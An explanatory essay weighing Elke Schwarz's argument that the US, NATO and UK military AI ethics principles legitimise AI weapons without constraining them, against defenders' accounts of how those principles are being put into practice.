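# Elke Schwarz's critique of the military AI ethics principles issued by states and alliances

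## The official principles and their critic

The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that the short lists of ethics principles governments have issued for military AI can take the place of ethical thought. In her view, such a list can ease the adoption of AI weapons by making them look acceptable, while restricting very little.

The dispute centres on three lists of principles for military AI. The US Department of Defense adopted five principles in February 2020, NATO agreed on six in October 2021, and the UK Ministry of Defence published five in June 2022. They are promises about how an organisation will build and use AI, such as that people will stay responsible for it and that someone will test it. Governments call keeping such promises "responsible AI".

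Schwarz is Professor of Political Theory at Queen Mary University of London and wrote *Death Machines: The Ethics of Violent Technologies* (2018). Her university staff profile, *Professor Elke Schwarz*, also lists her as vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who campaign for limits on autonomous weapons, so she writes as an advocate as well as a scholar. Her published view is milder than the bare claim suggests. In *Humanity-Centric AI for Armed Conflict* (2020), she called the US list "perhaps a good start". She told a House of Lords committee much the same about the UK's list in April 2023, in *Written Evidence (AIW0009)*, and added that it should remain a guide for "restricting the roll-out of military AI". Her claim depends on whether the principles can act as a constraint, meaning that they stop, delay or change a system or its use where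 the law alone would not have done so.

### The systems in question

Most of the argument concerns two sorts of military AI. The first is the autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines it as a weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". This includes weapons that a person can override but that do not need one to fire. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar definition, which Schwarz recommends. The UK government has declined to adopt one, arguing that an overly narrow definition "could become quickly outdated". The Lords committee disagreed, replying in UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* that other states manage with flexible definitions and that having one would help the UK to make meaningful policy.

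When Schwarz gave her evidence in 2023 she could still complain that much of the debate dealt in hypotheticals. That has changed. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which the drones flew beyond their operators' control and relied on software that developers had trained to find fuel canisters. One drone misjudged its path and killed three civilians who were running for shelter. Moffett calls this the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians. (None of the three lists applies to Russia, of course.)

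An AI targeting system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. In 2024, Israeli analysts used two such tools, Gospel and Lavender, to draw up target lists. The international lawyer Davit Khachatryan writes that such software has cut the time for a targeting decision from days to minutes, sometimes seconds. A person still nominally makes the decision, but may accept the machine's output without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. In *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance*, Schwarz (2024) extends her concern from fully autonomous weapons to targeting software.

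All three lists cover both sorts of system and much else. The US principles apply to combat and non-combat uses, NATO's to "all types of AI applications", and the UK's to everything from "battlespace to back office". The same sentence about reliability must therefore cover both a program that predicts when a jet needs maintenance and one that selects people to kill. This probably explains some of the vagueness.

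### The three lists

The US list came first. Klare (2019) reported in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* that in 2018 the Defense Secretary asked the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to propose principles. The board worked for 15 months, consulted more than 100 experts, tested its draft in a classified session on possible uses of AI in war, and delivered its text on 31 October 2019. The Defense Department announced its own version in February 2020.

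NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes its Principles of Responsible Use as a baseline for member states, some of which already had their own lists. The UK ministry spent 18 months developing its list with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, and more than 100 outside stakeholders, according to CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022).

The overlap is large:

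| Idea | United States (2020) | NATO (2021) | United Kingdom (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People answer for the system | Responsible | Responsibility and Accountability | Responsibility |
| Less unintended bias | Equitable | Bias Mitigation | Bias and Harm Mitigation |
| Staff understand the system | Traceable | Explainability and Traceability | Understanding |
| The system works as intended | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability |
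| People can switch it off | Governable | Governability | No separate principle; human control comes under Responsibility |
| Use is lawful | No separate principle | Lawfulness | No separate principle |
| Effects on people | No separate principle | No separate principle | Human-Centricity |

Responsibility means that an identifiable person answers for what a system does. The UK ministry wants to avoid a "responsibility gap", in which an autonomous system has caused harm and no person can fairly answer for it. Bias is a skew in a system's outputs, often caused by skewed training data; NATO mentions gender and ethnicity. The principles on understanding respond to the "black box" problem. Many machine-learning systems reach their results by steps nobody can fully trace, so the drafters want staff who know a system's limits, and methods and records that others can audit. A reliable system has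 a defined use, and people test it for that use throughout its life. Governability is the ability to notice that a system is misbehaving and disengage it.

Human-centricity appears only in the UK list. It requires officials to assess a system's good and bad effects on people, including "targets of military action", who "must be treated with respect", though with allowance for military necessity. The principle can also count in favour of a weapon. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence policy statement that contains the list, states that using some systems may be unethical, and that there may equally be "a strong ethical case" for using others.

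### How much the wording requires

Much in the official principles depends on the word "appropriate", some form of which appears in two of the five US principles and three of NATO's six. Under the US principle on responsibility, personnel will "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care", a phrase NATO adopted almost unchanged. The UK ministry wants systems "appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and explains that the level of understanding depends on a person's role and may include knowing when not to use a system. Neither the US nor the NATO list includes a comparable explanation. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, said in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* that the word "is open to a lot of interpretations". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC),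 did not really disagree, saying the principles were intentionally broad.

The full US principle on bias, as given in JAIC's *A Closer Look*, is "The Department will take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities." The qualifier "unintended" makes sense, since a targeting system has to treat combatants and civilians differently. But the principle sets no threshold, so a team that took some steps and left most of the bias in place could plausibly say it had complied.

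The adopted principles are a little weaker in substance than the Defense Innovation Board's draft of October 2019, *AI Principles*. The board wanted the department to "avoid" unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people, but the adopted text has "minimize" and doesn't mention harm. The board also wanted human beings to stay responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems, along with their development, deployment and use, but the department dropped the word "outcomes". The department did make the wording firmer by replacing the board's "should" with "will" in every principle.

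Some sentences in the UK principles are much harder to evade. There must be "no deployment or use without clear lines of responsibility and accountability", and officials should not accept that responsibility unless satisfied that they can exercise enough control. If any principle ever keeps a system out of service, it could well be this one. But "control" can be interpreted loosely. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the ministry requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which may consist of setting a system's operating limits in advance, with nobody watching in real time. Its example is a ship whose defences may have to fire on incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a human could react. Outside the principles, the same statement says more categorically that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them.

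### Their standing in law

All three lists are policy commitments, and their drafters worded them to avoid creating new law. NATO's principles "do not affect or supersede existing obligations and commitments", and the UK ministry used nearly the same words about legal obligations. The JAIC describes the US list as a way to "assist the U.S. military in upholding legal, ethical and policy commitments". In its report on how states buy military AI, the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) also puts legal obligations and policy commitments under separate headings.

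International humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict, binds states through custom and treaties such as the 1949 Geneva Conventions, whether or not a defence ministry has a list of AI principles. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid causing civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The UK carries out legal reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Conventions, which obliges a state to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The UN General Assembly affirmed in Resolution 79/239 of December 2024 that humanitarian law applies to military AI.

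This leaves fewer cases in which a principle could constrain states. NATO's principle of lawfulness adds no constraint, because it repeats a duty that member states already have. The principles on traceability and governability are more promising, because they could forbid something that the law allows. A weapon might well pass a legal review even though nobody had documented its training data, or even though operators could not deactivate it after launch.

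No court, inspectorate or treaty body has the job of applying the principles, so in effect each organisation checks itself. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, describes a trend towards ethical principles "without enforcement or compliance authorities", with the US list as the leading example. The US Defense Innovation Board could only advise. In the UK, a senior civil servant at the Ministry of Defence oversees the principles, with help from an ethics panel that has no decision-making powers.

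The CDEI, which helped to write the UK list, wrote on the day of publication that developing principles and policy "is not enough to ensure ethical outcomes", and that the ministry would have to put them into practice across the whole organisation. Schwarz made almost the same point in 2025, writing in *On the new demise of ethics* that a set of codified principles "does not guarantee ethics in practice". The two sides disagree about whether a list is a step towards ethical practice or a substitute for it.

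### What the lists are for

The organisations that issued the principles were open about wanting more AI, and sooner. NATO's strategy has four aims: to set an example in the responsible use of AI, to "accelerate and mainstream AI adoption", to protect the allies' own AI, and to guard against malicious use of AI by others.

The U.S. Defense Innovation Board ended its draft by assuring readers that it had not designed the principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities". When the Defense Department adopted its version, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said that the United States and its allies "must accelerate the adoption of AI", as quoted in FOX 5 NY's *DOD adopts 'ethical principles' for Artificial Intelligence*. Shanahan predicted, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, that whichever nation successfully put AI principles into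 practice would lead in AI for many years.

The UK Ministry of Defence intends its approach to "enable – rather than constrain" the adoption of AI across defence. It compares AI to electricity, arguing that nobody planning a major system starts by asking whether using electricity will make it unsafe. On this view, planners should set their ambitions first and rely on later processes for safety, because early limits would risk being "arbitrary, constraining and habitually out-dated". The ministry still emphasised adoption in June 2026, when its leaders wrote to all staff in *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) that "we must adopt and exploit AI faster than our adversaries". They also called for responsible and ethical use and promised to develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework.

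These passages support only limited conclusions about the principles. "Enable – rather than constrain" describes the UK's whole approach to AI, of which the principles are one part, and the UK concedes in the same statement that some weapons "may prove impossible to deliver in a safe and responsible manner". NATO's aims likewise belong to its strategy as a whole. Only the US sentence about not restricting capabilities is directly about the principles, and it came from an advisory board that did not speak for the department. Besides, a rule can speed up adoption in general and still block a particular system, as building codes arguably do.

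The documents do bear on the other half of Schwarz's claim, which concerns legitimation, or making a course of action appear acceptable, intentionally or not. The UK ministry warned that if it failed to address the ethical risks of AI, it might lose "public consent" and find its "ability to operate undermined". Merel Ekelhof, an exchange officer in the Pentagon's AI office who also sat on the UK ethics panel, went further in the Lieber Institute's *Translating AI Ethical Principles into Practice*. She wrote that nobody should see the US principles as constraints that hinder adoption, and that their purpose was to contribute to the "efficiency, effectiveness, and legitimacy" of the department's AI.

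## Schwarz's case against relying on the principles

Schwarz has made her case piecemeal since 2020, in a blog post, evidence to Parliament, interviews and essays. She argues that a list of principles cannot guarantee ethical conduct, a modest claim that even the people who drafted the lists mostly accept. She also argues that talk of "responsible AI" helps governments adopt AI weapons. That causal claim needs much stronger evidence. In these texts she criticises the US and UK lists by name but doesn't comment on NATO's, so applying her argument to NATO is an inference, though a fairly safe one where NATO copied the US wording.

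### Vague wording

In April 2020, two months after the Pentagon adopted its principles, Schwarz gave them faint praise but worried that their "often vague and abstract formulations" might serve as "a veneer of ethical propriety" instead of a robust set of limits. She credited the worry to Lucy Suchman, the anthropologist who had objected to the word "appropriate". The "veneer" phrase is probably Schwarz's paraphrase. Suchman's words, in an Associated Press story carried by PBS, were "I worry that the principles are a bit of an ethics-washing project". Ethics-washing means using ethical language to improve an organisation's image without changing what it does.

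The principles' vague wording makes them a veneer only because no outsider interprets them. A loose rule can restrict a great deal if a strict outsider interprets it.

The same news story contains better evidence that the principles eased adoption. Lieutenant General Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said the new principles were helping to regain the technology industry's support. Google had dropped out of Project Maven, which used algorithms to analyse aerial images from conflict zones, after its employees protested in 2018. Winning back reluctant suppliers is a form of legitimation, but the evidence for it here is one official's remark at the launch. Other companies had also already taken Google's place, so Maven had continued without any help from the principles.

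### Standards that weapons may not meet

By April 2023 Schwarz had a different objection. She told the House of Lords committee that joining a Royal Air Force workshop on the UK principles in 2022 had changed how she saw them. She said the five principles were "really rather core challenges" that in many cases nobody was likely to meet, and she discussed three of them.

Schwarz argued that nobody can responsibly use an autonomous weapon in a highly dynamic battle, or against people, unless they define responsibility "in a very narrow and technical sense". Such a definition might require only that a named officer has signed for the weapon, whereas moral responsibility presumably requires that the officer could foresee and direct what the weapon did well enough to deserve the blame. She added that adopting the narrow sense would go against the ministry's own principles.

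Schwarz's doubts about whether people can understand these systems start from the black-box problem, but developers also keep changing the systems. An operator who understood a weapon may not understand it after an update. Frequent updates also require frequent testing, perhaps every day, and she pointed out that testing a weapon in battle requires an actual battle. She made an exception for very narrow settings with variables that are easy to control. The ministry could reply that it asks only for "appropriate" understanding, so a commander has to know a system's limits but not its inner workings. That reply seems reasonable for a ship's missile defences but weak for software that has to keep adapting to a changing battlefield.

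Bias is her weakest example. She said there were "no clear pathways to eliminate bias", which may be true, but the UK principle calls for mitigating bias and the US one for minimising it, so a ministry can comply while falling well short of eliminating it. Her stronger point is that developers tend to build and test these systems on limited data, some of it synthetic, because nobody can model a battlefield accurately. If so, it may be hard even to measure how much bias is left.

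As part of her evidence, Schwarz wrote that most experts thought autonomous systems were "nowhere near" able to operate reliably in uncertain conditions, but claims about what AI can do go out of date quickly.

If Schwarz was right that autonomous weapons aimed at people cannot satisfy the UK principles, a ministry that took the principles seriously would have to keep those weapons out of service. The principles would ease adoption only if officials interpreted "responsibility" or "understanding" loosely enough to declare them satisfied. The fact that a standard cannot be met is therefore not by itself evidence that it legitimizes the weapons. Schwarz's advice to the Lords is consistent with this. She wanted the principles to guide restrictions, "especially in weapon systems", and wanted the government to revisit them often.

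### The limits of human control

The UK ministry relies on human control to keep people responsible for what a system does. Schwarz named cognition, knowledge and time as factors that weaken that control.

The problem with cognition is automation bias, and people are especially bad at overriding a machine when time is short. The problem with knowledge is that an operator increasingly sees the battlefield through the system itself, and so has little independent information for spotting its errors. Operators also tend not to know what data the developers used to train the system, or what biases that data might contain. The problem with time is that armed forces want these systems because they speed up action, which leaves less time to think.

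The three probably make each other worse. For example, someone with only ten seconds has no time to look for a second source and has to trust the screen.

Schwarz concluded that together they "eradicate the human ability to make appropriate moral decisions". This is a stronger claim than her premises support, because automation bias is a tendency, and someone who tends to agree can still sometimes refuse. She was more careful in 2020, when she wrote that the possibility of human control is "limited". She also allowed then that principles for responsible design might in theory overcome the problem one day, though she was wary of counting on it.

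She has since applied the point to AI targeting systems, where a person does approve each target. In Computer Weekly's 2024 article *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*, she predicted that "serial acceptances of targets without much scrutiny will be the norm". She based this on the logic of the software, the appeal of speed, and what the world had seen of Israel's operations in Gaza.

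### A thousand decisions an hour

In *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity of the military*, published in June 2025, Schwarz wrote that the Maven Smart System, an AI targeting system that NATO had recently bought, could allow small army teams to make up to "1,000 tactical decisions an hour". A team that made these decisions one after another would have only 3.6 seconds for each.

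The number comes from Probasco (2024), *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Army leaders hoped that Maven would help firing units make a thousand "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them.

Probasco didn't say how many people would share the work. The small team in the report comes from separate military exercises, in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. If 20 people divided a thousand decisions an hour equally, each would make 50 an hour and have 72 seconds for each one. If two people had to consider each target together, each pair would have 36 seconds per target.

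Seventy-two seconds is much better than 3.6, and it may be enough to dismiss a tractor that the software has mistaken for a tank, but it isn't long to find out who is inside a building. Schwarz doubts that people working at such speeds can take the precautions that humanitarian law requires.

Maven also saves time without reducing how much people think. According to Probasco, staff without it have to collect data, match munitions to targets and seek permission by hand, with plenty of room for error. Automating those tasks could leave people with more time for judgement if commanders use the time saved to check targets rather than process more of them. Given a goal of a thousand an hour, they seem more likely to process more.

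The US demand for "appropriate" judgement is vague. It sets no minimum time for each decision, so an army could make a thousand decisions an hour and report that it had complied.

Maven has spread since Probasco wrote. CSET reported in July 2026 that the US military had adopted such systems at command headquarters around the world. It also quoted Admiral Brad Cooper, who promised in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and then said that AI could cut processes that take hours or days to seconds. If Schwarz is right, Cooper could keep that promise and the human decision could still amount to very little.

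### Rules and judgement

In her 2025 essay *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz turns from particular lists of principles to the nature of ethics. She treats ethics as a practice between people, in which they deliberate about how their decisions affect others and take responsibility for those decisions, often without reaching a final answer.

She contrasts this with moral reasoning that works like an algorithm. Her main example is the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it and kills one. Philosophers add details such as a lever or a footbridge and ask how the answer changes. Schwarz sees the same habit in military estimates of "collateral damage", in which staff calculate what share of civilians an attack might harm. Ethics then becomes an exercise in which "systematic process matters more than substance".

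Schwarz argues that lists of principles can encourage this because people grow attached to having rules. She draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that people get used to having rules to apply more than to what the rules say. In a 2025 podcast from the Carnegie Council, an institute for ethics in international affairs, Schwarz said that people turn ethical principles into checklists when they should be "prompts to deliberate". A procurement team might, for instance, fill in the section on bias and feel that it had dealt with bias.

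Schwarz objects to treating a moral question as settled once a procedure has been completed. She doesn't object to rules as such. In the essay she says that ethical thought should inform laws, guidelines and rules, and should also make people question them.

It is a plausible account of how institutions behave, but Schwarz offers no case of an official who stopped thinking because a list existed. One of her own observations even counts against it. She told the Carnegie Council that audiences of all kinds now ask her whether ethics is "a luxury in warfare", and that she increasingly meets people who see it as a hindrance to effective action. If they find ethics a hindrance, they must expect it to restrict something, so a list of principles doesn't seem to have made them complacent.

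The essay gives good reasons to think that principles cannot guarantee ethical conduct. The stronger claim about adoption would need evidence that lists of principles displace judgement and that weapons are approved as a result.

### "Responsibility" as a stand-in for ethics

Schwarz argues most directly that the principles legitimize military AI when she discusses the word "responsible". She told Computer Weekly that the UK government's early 2024 response to the Lords committee's report on AI weapons disappointed her. She said a "relatively thin notion of 'responsibility'" had become a stand-in for deeper engagement with ethics.

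Schwarz described how the loosely defined term "responsible" helps governments that want autonomous weapons. A government applies the term to its own AI and so distinguishes responsible states, usually Western ones, from irresponsible ones, usually China or Russia. When critics ask whether a weapon is ethical, or whether it even works, the government can point to the character of its rivals. Schwarz called the contrast "effective in dismissing challenges raised by critics". One government had written that potential adversaries were "unlikely to be as responsible".

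Schwarz gives a more striking example in the 2025 essay. She reports that at an AI conference in Washington in 2024, a panel from the armed forces, government and the defence industry suggested that responsible powers must acquire AI weapons to deter irresponsible powers from using them. If the responsible powers then had to use the weapons, they would of course do so responsibly. This is a fairly clear case of legitimation, because the panel treated being responsible as a reason to acquire the weapons. But it is only one panel, and Schwarz doesn't report that anyone on it mentioned an official list of principles.

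Moral arguments for new weapons are also older than the lists of AI principles. In Computer Weekly's *AI interview* (2023), Schwarz traced the idea of "ethical weapons" to the Obama administration's heavy use of drones. Defenders said that drones would reduce civilian casualties, and many argued that using advanced technology was a "moral imperative" because it protected a country's own soldiers. Schwarz argued that convenience had made governments more willing to use force, and said that people now make similar moral arguments for autonomous weapons. If she is right about drones, governments could present a weapon as ethical years before any of them had published AI principles, so the principles may add to that effect but aren't necessary for it.

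In her most recent essay, *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (September 2026), Schwarz derives "responsibility" from the Latin for pledging something in return. To be responsible is to answer to somebody, and in war that includes the people force is used against. Work on responsible AI mostly concerns other things, such as how to design a system responsibly or turn requirements for its life cycle into policy. She calls these "important initiatives", but says they largely centre on complying with humanitarian law and other legal requirements, and "not all that is lawful is necessarily ethical". She concludes that rallying around "responsible AI" "runs the risk" of hollowing out ethical thought about new weapons.

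The criticism applies to the principles only in part. They are one source of the phrase "responsible AI", but some of them, such as the requirement that people can switch a system off, go beyond what the law clearly demands. "Runs the risk" is also much weaker than saying that the hollowing out has happened.

### Effect and intention

Principles can help legitimate military AI even when the officials who wrote them were sincere, because their ministry can later use them to dismiss critics. Schwarz told the House of Lords that "a lot of conscientious thought" had clearly gone into the UK's work on military AI.

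In a discussion of defence technology companies with the Carnegie Council, Schwarz explained how good intentions can blunt criticism. A company that has published its ethical commitments can always point to them, or ask whether the critic has met its civil liberties team. Schwarz thought that companies chose this messaging deliberately and knew that it worked as marketing, but she did not say that their leaders knowingly pretended to hold values that their products contradicted. She was talking about companies, so applying her point to defence ministries requires a small further inference.

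In 2024, Schwarz told Computer Weekly that it was difficult not to read the British government's answer to the Lords as an effort to get around the ethical issues and carry on as before. Even if that was the motive, it would show only what the government hoped its language would do. Evidence of an effect would be a contract, a vote or a deployment that went ahead because the principles had reassured people, and Schwarz doesn't identify one in these texts. Shanahan's remark about the technology industry comes closer to such evidence than anything she cites.

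### Her continuing use of the principles

Schwarz hasn't given up on the principles. In the same 2024 interview with Computer Weekly, she said she would be keen to see the Ministry of Defence's promised guidance on putting its principles into practice, and that "there might be hope still yet".

She also used the UK's policy to criticise the government's later plans. The strategic defence review of June 2025 recommended AI and autonomy as part of making the armed forces "ten times more lethal", with £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect weapons systems. It warned that Britain's competitors were unlikely to follow common ethical standards. Schwarz replied that this "might be so", but that it did not give the UK licence to become less ethical itself. She contrasted the review with the ministry's 2022 policy, which required AI used in armed conflict to comply fully with humanitarian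 law and called for reliable systems that people understand. She would have had little reason to hold the government to that policy if she thought it was only a veneer.

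## The case for the principles

Defenders of the principles mostly agree with Schwarz that a list guarantees nothing, but they reply that it is a first step. Merel Ekelhof of the Pentagon's AI office wrote for the Lieber Institute that putting the principles into practice was "even more important than adopting them in the first place". She noted that armed forces have long turned legal and ethical principles into manuals, doctrine and rules of engagement. On this view, the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment" needs training and orders behind it to restrain anyone, just as the Geneva Conventions do.

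### Turning principles into requirements

In June 2022, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, the Pentagon's plan for applying its five principles. Its six parts cover governance, users' trust in AI, care during development and purchase, checking requirements, engagement at home and abroad, and training. According to *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024), the plan divides the work into lines of effort, each with a responsible office and an estimated timeline. An office can therefore be questioned if it misses a deadline, which a list of principles alone would not allow. The part on requirements could matter most. In military procurement, a requirement is a formal statement of what a system has to do, so a principle written into the requirements can end up in a supplier's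 contract.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, had already worked out more of the detail. In *Responsible AI from Principles to Practice*, a 2022 Brookings Institution panel discussion, DIU's Jared Dunnmon recalled that suppliers welcomed the principles and then asked what they had to do. DIU responded with a list of questions for each stage of a project.

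The US principle on governability, a commitment that people can switch off a misbehaving system, shows how this works. Suppose a company is building software to find military vehicles in drone footage. At the planning stage, DIU asks whether the team has a process for identifying errors, correcting them and rolling the system back. To answer yes, the team needs to keep an older version in working order and decide when it would return to that version. During development, DIU asks who has the power to make and certify changes, and how the team will monitor performance after release. The project's records should therefore name a person and a procedure. Once the software is in use, the team has to keep testing it and checking its data. If it starts mistaking farm lorries for rocket launchers in snow, the tests should reveal the problem, and the named person can withdraw the software.

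This answers much of the complaint about vague wording, but Blanchard and colleagues found that DIU's questions come without criteria for a good answer, which leaves the ethical decisions to people on the project who may have no expertise in ethics. In the example, the questions don't specify how many mistakes should trigger a rollback, and a team in a hurry could pick a high number. Dunnmon also said that DIU wrote the questions for its own programmes and was not setting policy for the department.

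Other teams can use the U.S. Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, now called the AI Assurance Toolkit. The department's chief digital and AI office describes it as a "self-evaluation resource", so the people who want a project to succeed also assess it.

NATO's arrangements are looser. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which has one nominee from each member state, turns the Principles of Responsible Use into toolkits and a certification standard. Managers of NATO's own AI projects must periodically assess them against the principles and follow the standard once the board issues it. The board began work on the standard in February 2023 and planned to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). NATO added in its revised AI strategy of 2024 that test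 facilities in member states need to be able to determine whether an application is safe and in line with the principles. If a facility failed a system on those grounds, the principles would be acting as a real constraint.

Member states own the weapons and can choose whether to use the board's toolkits. Michael Street of NATO's technology agency told the Brookings Institution panel that NATO's lack of attack capabilities of its own gave his team "a bit of a get out". NATO has since bought the Maven targeting system, so its self-assessments should now cover at least one system that helps people choose targets. The board must also ensure that its work does "not raise unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI. This wording allows necessary barriers, but the board's listed functions don't include stopping a project.

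### Trust

The defenders' second argument is that adoption and restraint can go together. Soldiers won't rely on a tool that keeps failing, and a public that thinks its armed forces are reckless may withdraw its support. Requiring thorough testing therefore helps good systems enter service while keeping bad ones out. Ekelhof called the principles "force multipliers" for this reason. Michael Gibson of the UK Ministry of Defence told the Brookings panel that the ministry had to keep the trust of its staff, the confidence of industry and its licence to operate from the public.

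The argument is weaker for soldiers than it first appears, because it assumes that they trust systems about as much as the systems deserve. Automation bias suggests that soldiers often trust them too much. The Pentagon's 2022 plan recognises this problem. It aims for "justified confidence" and for operators to know a system well enough to tell when to doubt it. But soldiers mostly care whether a weapon works and whether it endangers their own side, so they could have well-founded confidence in a weapon that was too dangerous to the civilians living near its targets.

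It is weaker still for the public, who can't inspect classified test results and have to rely on what officials tell them. A government could therefore win public trust by publishing principles without making any weapon safer, which is what worries Schwarz.

Heather Roff, the main author of the Defense Innovation Board's principles, had a related worry about incentives. DIU tries to sign a contract within 90 days of advertising a problem. Roff praised DIU's questions but warned the panel that rapid buying could encourage people to match a product to a problem and then "deploy, deploy, deploy", without working out how to train users or fit the product into the wider force.

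### Allies and other states

Allies fight together, so a commander from one country may have to act on the output of another country's software. Shared principles give both countries the same idea of what the software's developers should have checked. Roff had also hoped for a "norm cascade", in which states adopt a standard because others already have, and she told the panel that one was happening. The similarity of the American, NATO and British lists supports her claim, though such close allies would probably have copied one another anyway.

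A better test is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring together governments, companies and researchers. The first summit, in The Hague in 2023, produced a "Call to Action" that 58 states endorsed. The second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that 63 endorsed.

Support fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its 20 principles at the time, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The principles affirm human responsibility for AI weapons and encourage states to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". The list of signatories in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45 states, including the UK and 23 other NATO members. It does not include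 the United States, which had endorsed the Seoul text, or China, Russia and Israel. Russia and Israel are two of the states that have used AI most visibly in war. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, thought it unclear whether there would be a fourth summit.

The fall doesn't necessarily mean that states had turned against the principles. Several attendees told Waldersee (2026), who covered the summit for Reuters, that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. But a norm isn't yet strong if states drop it when relations worsen. The signatories also declared, in the text published by REAIM (2026), that "the time has come to take steps towards operationalization" of the earlier principles, so three years after The Hague they still saw most of the practical work as still to come.

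The most detailed proposal to come out of the summits is GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an international commission that the Dutch government launched in 2023. The commissioners want "responsibility by design", which means building legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage, and into the armed forces that will use it. They argue that AI in war must comply with international law and that developers must engineer it so that people keep ultimate responsibility for every critical decision. Institutions, in their view, should also give those people the training and design features they need to exercise "informed human agency". The commissioners take Schwarz's points about cognition and knowledge seriously, because they don't assume that putting a person in charge is enough.

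The commission also recommended that states agree, "at a legally binding level", to keep decisions to authorise nuclear weapons under human control. It weakened this recommendation somewhat by allowing states to pursue the commitment through national policy declarations, which normally aren't legally binding. Still, its members evidently thought the most dangerous use of AI needed more than another principle.

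Some defenders of the principles draw the contrast between responsible and irresponsible powers that Schwarz thinks governments use to dismiss critics. Introducing the panel, Brookings president John Allen said that China and Russia "have no qualms about AI", and Gibson presented British values as a counter to "techno authoritarianism". The contrast fits the summits less well, since the states that endorsed the 2026 text include Pakistan, Kenya and Morocco.

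### Human judgement as the comparison

People at war often fall well short of the careful deliberation that Schwarz wants to protect. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, shaped by fear, memory and lack of time. Investigators have no direct record of what a frightened lieutenant was thinking, but software can log the information it processed and the options it ruled out, which can help to hold a commander to account.

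Filler adds that refusing to use AI can also be wrong. A commander who chooses a less discriminating human process over a more precise and tightly constrained system accepts avoidable civilian deaths.

DIU includes the comparison in its planning questions by asking how people do the task now. Dunnmon explained that a mediocre system can be valuable where people do a job terribly, but a system must be very good to improve on people who already do it well.

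This is a fair standard, and Schwarz's argument about automation bias doesn't meet it. She gives reasons to think that people supervise machines badly, but they may do even worse without the machines.

Almost nobody can make the comparison properly yet. Roff told the panel that the Pentagon lacked good data on human cognition and on how often people fail when working with these systems. The number of attacks matters too. If software halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but let an army strike ten times as often, the army would hit five times as many wrong targets.

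Filler also denies that AI inherently creates a responsibility gap. In the US Navy, a captain answers for a negligent collision even if the captain was asleep at the time. A commander who uses AI remains responsible in the same way, and any gap results from an institution's choice or negligence. This sounds like the narrow sense of responsibility that Schwarz rejects, in which somebody takes the blame for events they could not foresee, but Filler also requires commanders to be able to foresee a weapon's effects. If they can't reliably understand a system in the setting where they plan to use it, they may not use it. Strict enforcement of this condition would keep many machine-learning weapons off the battlefield, which Schwarz could hardly object to.

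### Better ways of applying the principles

Some academics accept much of Schwarz's diagnosis and still want to keep the principles. Blanchard and colleagues warn that without guidance on how to apply them, ethics efforts may become a "meaningless façade". They cite a 2018 study in which software developers and students who had read a code of ethics gave much the same survey answers as those who hadn't. This suggests that a list of principles does little to improve decisions, but it also weakens Schwarz's case, because reading the code doesn't seem to have dulled people's judgement either. The study didn't test ministries buying weapons, however, so it is limited evidence for either side.

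Blanchard and colleagues think defence organisations have skipped a step between writing principles and writing guidance. They compare the principles to those in a constitution, which can conflict in a particular case with no rule for which takes priority. For example, detailed records of how a targeting system works would help an auditor, but they would also help an enemy who stole them. Somebody has to decide how much to record, and that is an ethical choice even if it looks technical. The same is true of choosing whom to consult and how to audit a system. Blanchard and colleagues expect compliance to be superficial if a ministry measures it only with numbers.

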